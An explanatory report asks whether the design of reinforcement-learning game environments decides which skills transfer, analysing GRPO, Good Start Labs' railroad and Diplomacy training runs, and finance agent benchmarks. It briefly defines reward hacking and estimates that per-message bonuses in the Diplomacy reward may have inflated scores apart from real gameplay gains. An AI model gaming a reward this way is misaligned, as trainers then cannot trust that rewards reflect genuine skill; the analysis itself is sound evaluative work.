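# Does the Design of a Reinforcement-Learning Environment Determine Which Skills Transfer from a Training Game to Other Tasks?

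## Training environments, agent harnesses and what transfer means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers now apply the method to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The current wave began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. The tasks have since spread to spreadsheets, shopping sites and office software. Most of them need an environment, which is a program that presents a situation, accepts actions, changes its state in response and gives rewards.

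Games make convenient environments because they have well-defined states, a known set of actions and a reward that a program can verify, and because thousands of them already exist as software, as Hu, Huo and colleagues explain in *Lmgame Bench*. Few people need a language model that plays Tetris, so the aim is transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. Hu and colleagues report that training on Tetris and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing crates, improved results on diverse tasks. Good Start Labs, a company that trains models on games, reported in Every that thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and war, made a Qwen model better at the card game Hanabi, the word game Wordle and a test of customer support. The company also trained a model on a railroad and stock-trading board game. According to NerdHeadz's *Game Training Transfer to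 Real-World AI Work*, scores on financial research rose when the game ran as a many-step task with tools, but not when it ran as a choice of single moves.

If the same game can teach a transferable skill in one form but not in another, the form may matter more than the choice of game. Whether it does matters commercially, because a cheap game that taught office skills would replace many expensive simulated offices. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000.

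### One training step

One example of a training game is Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates around a small warehouse until each stands on a marked square. *TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to write small environments that each train one chosen skill. It prescribes a standard set of functions for these environments that make the order of events easy to follow.

The first function resets the game with a seed, a number that determines the level. A second returns a text description of the walls, crates and targets. The agent harness, the software between the model and the environment, then builds a prompt containing the rules, the board description, the available moves or tools, any record of earlier turns the designer wants to keep, and the answer format. The model writes text, usually some reasoning followed by a move such as "push right". The harness searches the text for the move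 and passes it to a third function, which updates the board. If the harness finds no legal move, the environment can mark the turn as invalid. A model may therefore lose points because of a strict answer format even when its reasoning was sound.

In a single-turn environment, the attempt ends after the model gives one answer, and the grader scores it. In a multi-turn environment, the harness sends the new board back to the model after each turn until the crates are in place or the turns run out. *Training Agentic Reasoners* (Brown, 2025) describes the code for this as a loop that checks whether the attempt is over and, if not, runs another turn. Tool use follows the same cycle. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains that when a model issues a command, such as a click at certain coordinates, a software layer translates it into an action in the underlying application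 and returns the result as the next observation.

A trajectory is the record of one complete attempt, from first observation to final reward. The training software collects several trajectories, compares their rewards and changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. When someone gives the model a different task, only the weights carry over, not the game, the harness or the record of moves, so any transfer has to come through the weights.

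Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formal version. They define an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has these components:

- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set of possible observations Ω, with a function O for the probability of each;
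- a discount factor γ, below one, which makes later rewards count for less.

The model has no direct access to the state, so it chooses each action based on the history so far. Training aims to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards. Under this formalism, one game can yield many environments. The rules of Sokoban fix the possible boards and the effect of each push, but they leave open what the model reads and in what form, how it may express its actions, and what earns a reward.

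### What a designer chooses

The designer of a training game has six main things to settle.

- Observations. The model may receive the board as a grid of characters, a paragraph or a screenshot, in full or in part, with or without a history of earlier turns.
- Actions and tools. A move can be one keystroke or a packaged routine that walks to the nearest crate. Tools let the model do things that are not moves at all, such as running code or searching a rulebook.
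- Number of turns. The attempt can end after one answer or run for hundreds of steps.
- Reward. It can arrive once, at the end, or after each step. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to the reward for the outcome is reward shaping. Brown's Wordle environment paid for finding the hidden word and paid more for finding it in fewer turns. A careless reward invites reward hacking, in which the model earns reward in a way the designer did not intend.
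- Opponents. In a game for several players, the other seats can go to a fixed program, to another language model or to copies of the model in training.
- Range of tasks. The designer picks one level or thousands, one game or many, and how hard they are. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a smooth spread of difficulty was a very important feature.

Writers use these terms differently. Brown says that environments are "basically harnesses". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) further divides the harness into the loop that calls the model and a "scaffolding" of prompts and tool descriptions, and acknowledges that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. Distinguishing the game from the harness helps with questions about transfer, because a designer can replace the harness without changing the game's rules.

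Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model working together. Measuring what training did to the model therefore requires running the test with the same harness before and after training.

Studying the six choices one at a time is difficult. *MENTOR* (2025), a study of reward design for tool use, used only a sandbox where tools run as code and a program can check the results. According to the paper, a difference between two reward schemes in a web browser or a desktop might come from failures of perception, state tracking or interface control. Comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn training have the same problem, because turning a one-move puzzle into a long task with tools usually changes the observations, the actions and the timing of the reward at once.

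### How GRPO turns rewards into new weights

Many of the experiments on transfer use GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, for the final stage of the step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), typically trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and measures each attempt against that estimate. GRPO does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm measures each attempt against the others in the group:

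advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts at one Sokoban level earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm makes the text of the first and fourth attempts more probable and the text of the second and third less probable. It keeps the change small by limiting how much credit an update can gain from shifting a probability and by penalizing drift away from a reference copy of the model.

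Two laboratories that both report using GRPO may not be running quite the same algorithm, because details of the arithmetic differ between implementations. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figure of 0.5 comes from dividing the sum of squared distances by four, as in Li and colleagues' formula. Dividing by three, the usual correction for small samples, gives about 0.58 and advantages of roughly ±0.87. *OR Else* also describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias towards longer responses.

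If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the level contributes nothing to training. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. If only one of the 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so one lucky attempt can have a large effect on training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

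How the advantage spreads over an attempt matters most for transfer. When the reward comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token, or word-piece, the model wrote. Every step in a successful multi-turn trajectory therefore gets credit, including any check of the rules, second look at a tool's output or change of plan before the winning move. A single-turn attempt contains no second look at a tool's output, so training on it cannot strengthen that habit directly. This is a mechanical reason to expect design to matter, but it does not establish that a habit strengthened in a warehouse puzzle will carry over to spreadsheet tasks.

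### Near transfer, far transfer and transfer gain

Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training task, such as new levels of the same game. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little visible content with the training task, as when training on Diplomacy helps with customer support. Many cases fall between the two, and the labels used in the literature can mislead. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two mathematics tests and counted all its other benchmarks as "out-of-domain", including tests of mathematics in Chinese, which are much closer to the training task than customer support is to Diplomacy.

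*EnvHarness* (2026) tests the middle ground more neatly. It drew skills from all but one type of task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and tested only on the type left out, so any gain must come from behaviour that carries across types. But there is no agreed measure of the distance between training and test tasks. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) attributes this difficulty to models' earlier training data, which varies along so many dimensions that it is hard to say what lies outside it. An office task that looks very different from a board game may be similar to something in the model's earlier training.

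Transfer gain is the score on the target task after training minus the score before. The invented figures below compare two versions of one training game by the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Before training | After single-turn training | Gain | After multi-turn training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training game | 20 | 60 | +40 | 58 | +38 |
| Second game | 30 | 34 | +4 | 39 | +9 |
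| Office task | 40 | 40 | 0 | 46 | +6 |

The first row shows how well the model learned the game, and the other two rows show transfer. For the office task, the effect of design is the difference between the two gains, 6 − 0 = 6 points. A study that ran only the multi-turn version would also find a gain of 6, but researchers could not attribute it to the design, because any version of the game might have produced the same gain.

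*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a test of fairly near transfer. The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the dungeon game NetHack and tested it on unseen tasks in MiniHack, a set of smaller challenges built from the same game. When the model acted through primitives, the basic single actions, its success rate rose from 12.2% to 24.8% (12.6 points). When it acted through skills, routines that bundle several actions, the rate rose from 56.5% to 61.8% (5.3 points). Primitives produced the larger gain, but the model with skills still solved more than twice as many tasks. Training removed a similar share of the earlier failures in both cases, about 14% with primitives and 12% with skills. A ranking of designs by raw gain can therefore partly reflect their starting scores, because a low score leaves more room to improve.

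### The strong claim and the weaker claim

The strong claim is that the design of the environment determines which skills transfer. SuperAnnotate, which sells tools for training data, makes a version of this claim when it writes that "the environment defines what the agent can learn." NerdHeadz, a software agency, draws the same conclusion from the railroad game. The weaker claim is that design is one influence alongside the starting model, the content of the game and the amount of training. Hugging Face is closer to this view when it says that what a model sees in training "shapes" what it learns.

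Taken literally, the strong claim is false under GRPO, because the advantages depend on how often the starting model succeeds. A model that never scores in an environment learns nothing about the task there, while a stronger model may learn a lot from the same levels. Brown says that a 7-billion-parameter Wordle agent worked partly because it had first trained on example games. The strong claim is defensible only as the claim that design matters more than everything else for models that succeed at least some of the time.

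The role of content is harder to judge. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other capabilities. The subject matter could explain this, which would support the weaker claim. The single-turn design could explain it equally well, since most mathematics tasks give the model no tools and require a single answer.

Experiments need to vary the game and the model as well as the design to show whether design determines which skills transfer or is only one influence among several. If design determines transfer, the pattern of transfer should stay largely the same when researchers swap one game for another inside the same harness, or one capable model for another. If design is one influence among several, the pattern should shift with each swap. An experiment with one model, one game and two designs can show that design matters,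 but not that it matters more than the model or the game, because it holds both constant. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of the field still lists the relationship between environments and capabilities as future work.

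## The railroad game experiment and its link to financial research

Good Start Labs trained one model on *1830: The Game of Railroads and Robber Barons*, using two different training designs. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, published the write-up on 15 September 2026 as "Can Skills Learned in Games Transfer to Real-World Work?" According to its one-line summary, "one version improved at financial research" and the training design made the difference. The details of the training and testing given here come from a longer, second-hand account that NerdHeadz published the next day.

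Good Start Labs has a commercial interest in the result. Every, a media and software company, built the business in-house and spun it out in October 2025 with $3.6 million in funding, led by the investors General Catalyst and Inovia. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025) says the company's purpose is to generate reinforcement learning data for frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper spins out Good Start Labs from Every* (2025) says it sells those labs training data generated through gameplay. A finding that games teach office skills is therefore also evidence that the company's product works. NerdHeadz is not a disinterested reviewer either, because it sells AI development services and links to them from its account.

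AI Engineer's *Alex Duffy*, a conference profile of the company's chief executive, gives the most cautious description of the result. It reports "apparent improvements" in research involving corporate filings and calls the work an early investigation and "not proof of universal transfer".

### How 1830 works

1830 is a board game about railway companies in the north-eastern United States, and especially about who owns them. Play alternates between trading rounds and operating rounds. In a trading round, players buy and sell shares in eight companies, and whoever holds the most shares in a company becomes its president. In an operating round, each president lays track, buys trains and runs them between cities to earn income. The president then either pays the income out to shareholders, which raises the share price, or keeps it in the company's treasury, which lowers the price.

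The winner is the player with the most personal wealth, counting cash and shares, so a president can profit by running a railway badly. In one well-known manoeuvre, the president strips a company of its useful assets, sells the shares before the price collapses and leaves another player in charge of a railway that cannot afford a train. According to the Internet Archive's entry for a 1995 computer version, the game emphasises running a company and "manipulating the stock market" more than managing a railroad.

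According to NerdHeadz, the game contains no randomness beyond the initial turn order. This makes training easier, because a program can compute the exact effect of every move and is never rewarded for a lucky dice roll. The result still depends on what the other players do, so a purchase that works well against one opponent can fail badly against another. NerdHeadz does not say who or what the other players in the experiment were.

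NerdHeadz also says that the game "had never mentioned finance explicitly", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of 1830 as a game built around stock market mechanics. A player has to compare returns on shares, watch a company's cash and judge when a price will fall. But 1830 lacks the usual materials of financial research, such as annual reports, accounting categories and databases of company figures. The game and the test therefore share some subject matter, but not the documents or the vocabulary.

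### The two designs

The model had 30 billion parameters, mid-sized for an open model. NerdHeadz describes the two versions of its training as follows.

| | Single-turn design | Multi-turn design |
|---|---|---|
| What the model saw | One state of the game | An environment that it explored over many steps |
| What the model did | Picked a move | Used tools and adapted to what it found |
| What earned reward | Not stated | Not stated |
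| Play of 1830 after training | Improved | Improved |
| "Finance-Agent" score after training | No improvement reported | Improved |

NerdHeadz calls the gain in financial research meaningful, but its description of the experiment gives no scores, no number of test questions or training runs, and no control beyond the comparison of the two designs. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the single-turn model's finance result stayed level or fell. A fall is quite possible, because training a model to answer immediately could make it less likely to look things up. If it did fall, part of the gap between the two versions would come from damage done by single-turn training, and the benefit of multi-turn training would be smaller than the gap.

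The two designs are also easiest to compare when both versions learn 1830 about equally well, because a difference on the finance test must then come from the kind of skill the model acquired. If the multi-turn version became a much stronger player, it may have done better at finance because it learned more overall.

The missing information about the reward is a serious gap, because if Good Start Labs used different kinds of reward in the two versions, the experiment compared two rewards as well as two interfaces. A program can tell at once whether a move in the game 1830 is legal, but the value of buying a share may become clear only many rounds later. To score a single move, a designer could let a program play the game out from that point, compare the move with a stronger player's choice, or estimate how good the resulting position is. For a multi-turn attempt that covers a whole game,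 the designer could instead use the player's final wealth.

"Multi-turn" is also ambiguous here. The model may have played a long series of moves, calling tools along the way, or it may have made many tool calls to investigate one position and then chosen a single move. The second design would be a lot like financial research, where an analyst looks up facts, does a calculation and gives one answer. The transfer would then be nearer than the difference in subject matter, railways and corporate filings, suggests.

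### Which finance benchmark the company used

The test that NerdHeadz calls "Finance-Agent" may be one of two tests. The first is Finance Agent, a benchmark run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. DIVE's *Finance Agent Benchmark*, a results page from a project on training models to use tools, includes a test with almost the same name, in which the model retrieves filings from EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public archive, and extracts information from web pages. The second is the FinQA environment from Snorkel AI, a data company. It has 290 questions about the annual reports of 22 public companies, which the model answers by querying tables.

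It is unclear whether the test was Vals AI's benchmark or Snorkel's. The name suggests Vals AI's, but NerdHeadz lists the tasks as querying a database, reasoning over structured data, writing functions and calculating answers, which suggests Snorkel's. Those tasks don't rule out the Vals AI benchmark, because a writer might loosely call EDGAR a database. AI Engineer's phrase about corporate filings fits both.

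The choice of test matters because Snorkel's benchmark is closer to the railroad game than the Vals benchmark is. A model that has learned to query the state of a game of 1830 through tools has practised something close to querying a table of company figures, which Snorkel's benchmark requires. The Vals benchmark requires searching the web for the right filing and finding the relevant passage in hundreds of pages, which is further from anything the game requires. A gain on the Vals benchmark would therefore be more surprising than the same gain on Snorkel's.

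### Four explanations for the difference

The financial content of 1830, the practice with tools, the longer attempts, or the larger amount of training text might have helped. Comparing the two designs provides evidence about the first factor but little about the other three.

Both the single-turn and multi-turn versions of the model got better at the same stock-market game, but only the multi-turn version improved at financial research. Getting better at a game about shares was therefore not enough to raise the finance score, at least at the level of play that the single-turn model reached. The game's financial content could still have been necessary. The multi-turn model may have used its tools to work out dividends and compare share prices, which could have helped with company accounts in a way that using the same tools in a game about castles would not. It may also have processed more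 financial material, because it spent many steps on each attempt. Training the model on a game without money in the same agent harness would show how much the subject contributed.

Practice with tools has the most support from outside the experiment. Snorkel AI's *How tool discipline let a 4B model outsmart a 235B giant* reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on simple questions, each answerable from a single table. The trained model answered 66.3% of an internal test correctly on the first try. Versions also trained on harder questions spanning several tables scored 61.6% when the two kinds were mixed and 64.8% when the harder ones came later. Snorkel credits the general habits of looking at what tables exist before querying them, checking the data, and trying again after an error. A board game with tools could reward all of these. But the training questions were also about finance,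 so the result shows habits carrying over from easy financial questions to hard ones, which is a much smaller step than from a railroad game to financial research.

DIVE tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on finance tasks with tools it had not used in training. The model solved 2.0% of the tasks at the start, 28.0% after supervised training (imitating example solutions), and 34.0% after reinforcement learning. Its initial score was probably low mainly because it could not operate the tools well enough to reach the accounting, rather than because it lacked accounting knowledge. If so, any training that teaches competent tool use would raise its score. Whether Good Start Labs' model started in a similar position is unknown, because NerdHeadz gives no score from before training.

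Long attempts could teach skills other than tool use, such as remembering what has already been found, noticing when a plan has failed and continuing until there is an answer. Learning persistence would help a model that often gives up early on finance questions, whichever tools it trained with. Long attempts and tool use go together, though, because every tool call adds a turn. A designer can separate them with a long game that has no tools or a short task that allows one calculation before the answer, but the railroad experiment, as described, included neither.

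A difference in the amount of training text is one of the hardest explanations to exclude. When Good Start Labs trained a model on Diplomacy, another of its environments, it capped each reply at 1,024 tokens and each complete trajectory at 32,000, about 31 times as much. If the two versions of 1830 differed by a similar factor and received the same number of attempts, the multi-turn model trained on far more text.

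Training both versions on the same amount of text would create a new imbalance, because the single-turn model would get many more attempts and separate rewards. Training time and compute could also be equalized, but no experiment can equalize everything at once. A practical test is to keep training the single-turn version well past the point where the amounts of text are equal. If its finance score never changed, too little training would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

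Taken at face value, the experiment suggests only that the combined changes to the environment matter for transfer. It doesn't establish NerdHeadz's conclusion that the multi-turn design produced "genuinely transferable reasoning habits", because a model that had only learned to issue tool calls reliably would show the same pattern of results. NerdHeadz also claims in its subtitle that game-trained models are beating traditionally trained ones on real tasks, but the experiment it describes compares two kinds of game training and includes no traditionally trained model.

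### The Diplomacy training run

Good Start Labs had reported transfer from the board game Diplomacy seven months earlier. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, without using dice. Players use armies and fleets to compete for 34 supply centres, which are cities and regions that each support one unit, and a player who controls 18 wins.

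The company grew out of AI Diplomacy, a project in which existing language models played Diplomacy against one another. AI Engineer describes one match in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took an early lead, OpenAI's o3 won through shifting alliances and Anthropic's Claude Opus was easy to manipulate. Those matches only tested the models, but the later work used the game for training.

Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, says the model was Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that it improved by "over 10 percent" on Hanabi, Wordle and other games. Duffy also reports gains on the customer support test, Tau2, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's benchmark for industrial work such as monitoring and maintaining equipment, but gives no figures for either.

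The 10 percent figure for games is also ambiguous. A model that starts at 40% would finish at 44% if the gain is relative to its starting score, or at 50% if the gain is in percentage points. It is also unclear whether every game improved by that much or 10 percent is an average over several.

Duffy argues that games reward particular behaviours, which then appear in other tasks. Diplomacy trains a player to keep track of context, cope with shifting priorities and communicate strategically, and a customer support agent needs the same skills when a traveller changes a request halfway through. The idea is plausible, but Duffy illustrates it with colleagues' memories, including one of learning to time the parts of a meal from the strategy game StarCraft, and such memories are weak evidence about language models. The reported gains fit Duffy's explanation, but better tool use would explain them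 equally well, since Tau2 also tests whether a model can operate software for a customer.

### What the published adapter shows

Good Start Labs has released a Diplomacy model and described its training in *Diplomacy RL*. The release is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original model. Training changes only these extra weights. It started from the July 2025 instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B, with no preliminary training on example games.

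The model always played France against six copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast, whose weights stayed fixed. It had 12 tools for listing its units, checking which orders were legal, sending and reading messages, submitting orders, keeping a diary and looking up the rules. Diplomacy divides each year into phases, and an attempt lasted up to ten phases, with a limit of 40 turns per phase. The company used GRPO with groups of 16 attempts and up to 128 attempts per update, and left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

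The main part of the reward depended on supply centres. France starts with three, and in each phase the model earned

1.0 × (change in centres) + 0.2 × (centres − 3)

The first term rewards a capture once, and the second adds reward in every phase that France keeps the new territory, so an early capture is worth more than a late one. If France goes from three centres to five, it receives 2.0 for the captures and 0.4 per phase for as long as it holds them.

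There were smaller payments for conduct:

- 0.02 for each message sent in a movement phase, when players negotiate and give orders;
- a deduction of 0.05 for each message in the retreat and adjustment phases, when there is little to negotiate;
- a deduction of 0.1 for each malformed tool call;
- a deduction of 0.5 if the attempt ran over its limit on text.

The run took 95 hours in December 2025 and stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates, by which time the model had made 3,184 attempts. Good Start Labs reports these averages from training:

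| Step | Reward | Supply centres | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

Reward more than tripled, while the number of supply centres rose by 0.94, or about 24%. That is a modest gain, since human players commonly reach five centres in the first year by taking Spain and Portugal, two unowned centres next to France.

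A rough calculation suggests that messages account for a noticeable part of the reward. It assumes that the reported 4.87 centres are those France held at the end of an attempt, and that France held all of them through all ten phases. Captures would then add 1.87 points and holding territory would add 10 × 0.2 × 1.87 = 3.74, for a total of 5.61. The average reward at step 24 was 7.01, so the other 1.40 points would have to come from messages, which at 0.02 points each is about 70 messages per attempt. France begins with three centres and has to capture the rest, so the reward for holding territory was probably lower and the share from messages higher. The estimate for messages would be too high only if France often held more territory in the middle of an attempt than at the end.

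The rise in turns per attempt, from 117 to 221, could mean that the model learned to send more messages or that it consulted the board and the rules more often. The difference matters for transfer because checking the state of things before acting is useful in customer support, whereas sending messages to earn 0.02 each has no obvious use in other tasks. Each message earns the same amount regardless of its content, so the strategic communication that Duffy has in mind could earn extra reward only indirectly, by helping France gain or keep territory.

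Good Start Labs states that the run had no held-out evaluator, meaning no test on situations kept apart from training, and that its figures are training rewards, not a benchmark. The figures show that the model earned more reward as France against one fixed opponent, but they do not measure whether it would play Austria better, beat a different opponent, or improve at Hanabi or customer support.

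### Whether the adapter is the model in the article

Several facts suggest that the adapter is the model described in Duffy's article. Both involve the same company, the same game and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The run took place in December 2025, before the article appeared on 3 February 2026. The run's 3,184 attempts also fit the phrase "thousands of rounds", if a round means an attempt.

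However, the adapter's description mentions neither the article nor any of the four benchmarks. It lists the system prompt for France and the 12 tools from training as requirements, which would be odd for a model that the company also tested on card games and equipment maintenance. Earlier versions from the same run exist, and the company may have done other runs. The lack of an evaluator during training does not rule out the identification, since someone could have tested the finished adapter afterwards. The identification is likely but unconfirmed.

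If the two models are the same, the reported transfer came from a tenth of the planned training. Twenty-five updates are few for teaching a large model a new way of reasoning, but they could be enough to elicit abilities it already had, for instance by getting it to call tools more carefully or work longer before stopping. That would still be useful to a customer, though cheaper training than thousands of games of Diplomacy might achieve it. If the article describes another model, the published rewards and settings don't explain how that model improved at customer support.

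In either case, the Diplomacy work can help separate transferable skills from shared subject matter, which 1830 could not. Diplomacy has no share prices or company accounts, and it has nothing to do with airline bookings or industrial equipment. If the gains on Tau2 and AssetOpsBench are real, shared subject matter is a poor explanation for them. Negotiation skills might explain an improvement in customer support, but they are less useful for monitoring equipment, where tool use and persistence are more plausible explanations. The company has reported no single-turn version of the Diplomacy training for comparison, so the run cannot show that the multi-turn design caused the gains.

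## Financial research benchmarks and what else raises scores on them

To judge whether a railroad game taught a model anything unusual about financial research, it helps to know what the test requires and how much other training raises the score. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Vals AI test that Good Start Labs may have used. Finance professionals wrote and checked its 537 questions, which concern the documents that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, experts at banks and hedge funds identified research on these filings as a core task for nearly every financial analyst.

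### One question, from search to grade

One of the questions is how the gross profit per unit of Carvana, a used-car retailer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The agent harness gives the model four tools: a web search, a search of the EDGAR archive, a parser that saves the text of a web page, and a retrieval tool that puts a question to the saved text. A successful attempt could go like this:

1. Find the filings. The model searches EDGAR for Carvana's annual reports, supplying the type of form, the company's identification number and a range of dates. The search returns a list of filings without their text.
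2. Read them. The model saves the relevant reports and asks the retrieval tool for gross profit per unit. If a report is too long, the tool returns an error and the model has to request a part of it.
3. Extract the figures, which are $2,852 for 2019 and $7,196 for 2024.
4. Calculate. The harness has no calculator, so the model works out the annual growth rate in its own text: (7,196 ÷ 2,852)^(1/5) − 1, or 20.3%. A model that counts six years instead of five intervals gets 16.7%.
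5. Answer, with sources.

A second language model grades the answer against five checks. Two cover the dollar figures, one covers the growth rate, and two cover the reasons for the increase, namely greater efficiency and new products such as financing fees. The grader also checks for contradictions with the expert's answer. Bigeard and colleagues require an answer to pass every check.

The question does not mention a growth rate or ask for reasons. A model could find both dollar figures, report them correctly and still fail because it had not learned what an analyst would expect in the answer.

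### Financial knowledge and careful tool use

The benchmark has nine types of question, which differ in how much finance they require.

| Question type | Questions | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Find a stated figure |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Find and summarize a passage |
| Complex retrieval | 29 | Combine several documents |
| Numerical reasoning | 83 | Find figures and calculate |
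| Beat or miss | 69 | Compare a company's forecasts with its results |
| Trends | 33 | Compare figures over time |
| Adjustments | 43 | Reconcile official and adjusted profit measures |
| Financial modeling | 47 | Choose and apply a financial calculation |
| Market analysis | 34 | Make companies comparable and explain differences |

The first six types, which make up 413 questions or 77% of the total, mainly require a model to find the right material and do simple arithmetic. The last three depend more on professional knowledge. For example, one modeling question asks for Amazon's "M&A firepower", which is the company's cash plus what it could borrow, up to twice its annual earnings under a particular definition of earnings. The division between the two groups is only approximate, as the Carvana grading shows. The benchmark's preferred score weights each type equally, so the last three types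 count for a third of the score although they contain only 23% of the questions.

Poor tool use accounted for some of the worst results in 2025. Llama 4 Maverick scored 3.1%. It made an average of 1.7 tool calls per question and tried to extract information from documents that did not exist. GPT-4o Mini scored 10.8%. It averaged 24.8 calls per question but often repeated a failing search without changing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explored widely with few errors and scored 44.3%. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of tool use. Good tool use did not guarantee a correct answer either, since OpenAI's o1 called the right tools in the right order on a question about the defence company RTX and still got it wrong.

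Scores have since risen, on a harder test. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes a version with 927 questions on which, at first, no model exceeded 58% even with credit for partly correct answers. Models handled simple retrieval, but none scored above 23% on the two hardest categories, financial modeling and precedents. On version 2.1, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed these results on 19 November 2026:

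| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 |

Inkling 2 Small scored within two points of the leader at about a twenty-seventh of the cost, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored well below both. The score evidently depends on something narrower than general ability, so specialized training could raise it.

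### Training on many tools

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's score on Finance Agent without training it on that benchmark. To create the practice tasks, a language model receives a topic and 15 to 50 tools chosen at random from a collection of 373, which covers finance, medicine, biology, academic research and general work. It uses the tools to gather facts, then writes a question that those facts answer. Each question comes with a known answer and at least one way of reaching it. Other systems often write the question first and then check whether the available tools can answer it.

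Qwen3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter starting model, first learned to imitate 48,000 successful attempts by a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. It then trained with GRPO on 3,200 tasks that it already solved in one to five of eight attempts. The reward depended on both a correct final answer and valid tool calls.

The main rival was a model from *EnvScaler* (2026), which uses programs to build simulated software that an agent can query and change. Li and colleagues describe its two stages: it builds the skeleton of an environment, then adds starting states, tasks and rules for checking the result. Chen and colleagues tested all these models on Finance Agent:

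| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 2.0 |
| SWE-Dev-8B, trained on software engineering | 3.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B, trained on web research | 4.0 |
| EnvScaler-8B | 14.0 |
| DIVE-8B after supervised training | 28.0 |
| DIVE-8B after reinforcement learning | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the model that DIVE-8B imitated | 34.0 |

Chen and colleagues used only the benchmark's 50 public questions, so each question is worth two points. The score rose from 2.0 to 34.0, or from one correct answer to 17, which is far too large a gain to be chance. Reinforcement learning added six of those points, or three questions, and that gain is much less certain. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, so the total gain is a poor comparison for a game that trains by reinforcement learning alone.

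The low scores of SWE-Dev and WebExplorer show that practice with tools does not always help. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-8B supervised training on web research with only two tools, search and browsing. With 12,000 examples, its score on part of FinSearchComp, a test of financial search, rose from 28.6% to 55.1%. Its Finance Agent score rose only from 2.0% to 5.5%, and with four times as many examples it was 4.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that the gain was small because models trained on a fixed set of tools learn a rigid routine that fails with unfamiliar ones.

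The same training can thus look like a large success or a near failure depending on the finance test, which limits how far tool use can explain the railroad result. If using tools in the railroad game helped, the model must have learned something more adaptable from it than a search-and-browse routine.

### Training on simple financial tables

Snorkel AI's environment, the other candidate for the railroad experiment's test, doesn't require the model to search for filings. The model receives tables already extracted from annual reports and has four tools: one lists a company's tables, one describes a table, one runs a database query and one calculates. Snorkel worked with rLLM, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, whose documentation describes the training. The team assembled 5,110 questions about 207 companies, trained the model on 4,030 of them using GRPO, and used GPT-5-nano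 to judge whether answers were correct.

According to rLLM's model card, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on Snorkel's benchmark from 27.9% to 59.7%. Qwen3-235B, a model almost sixty times as large, scored 51.4%. The larger model probably knew more about finance, so its lower score suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. A talk summarized by AI Engineer illustrates the change in behaviour with a question about YouTube's advertising revenue, which the trained model began by listing the available tables. Snorkel AI also says that large general models invent column names, ignore constraints and write queries that return nonsense. The trained model's gain is near transfer, because the training and test questions involve the same tools and the same kind of document.

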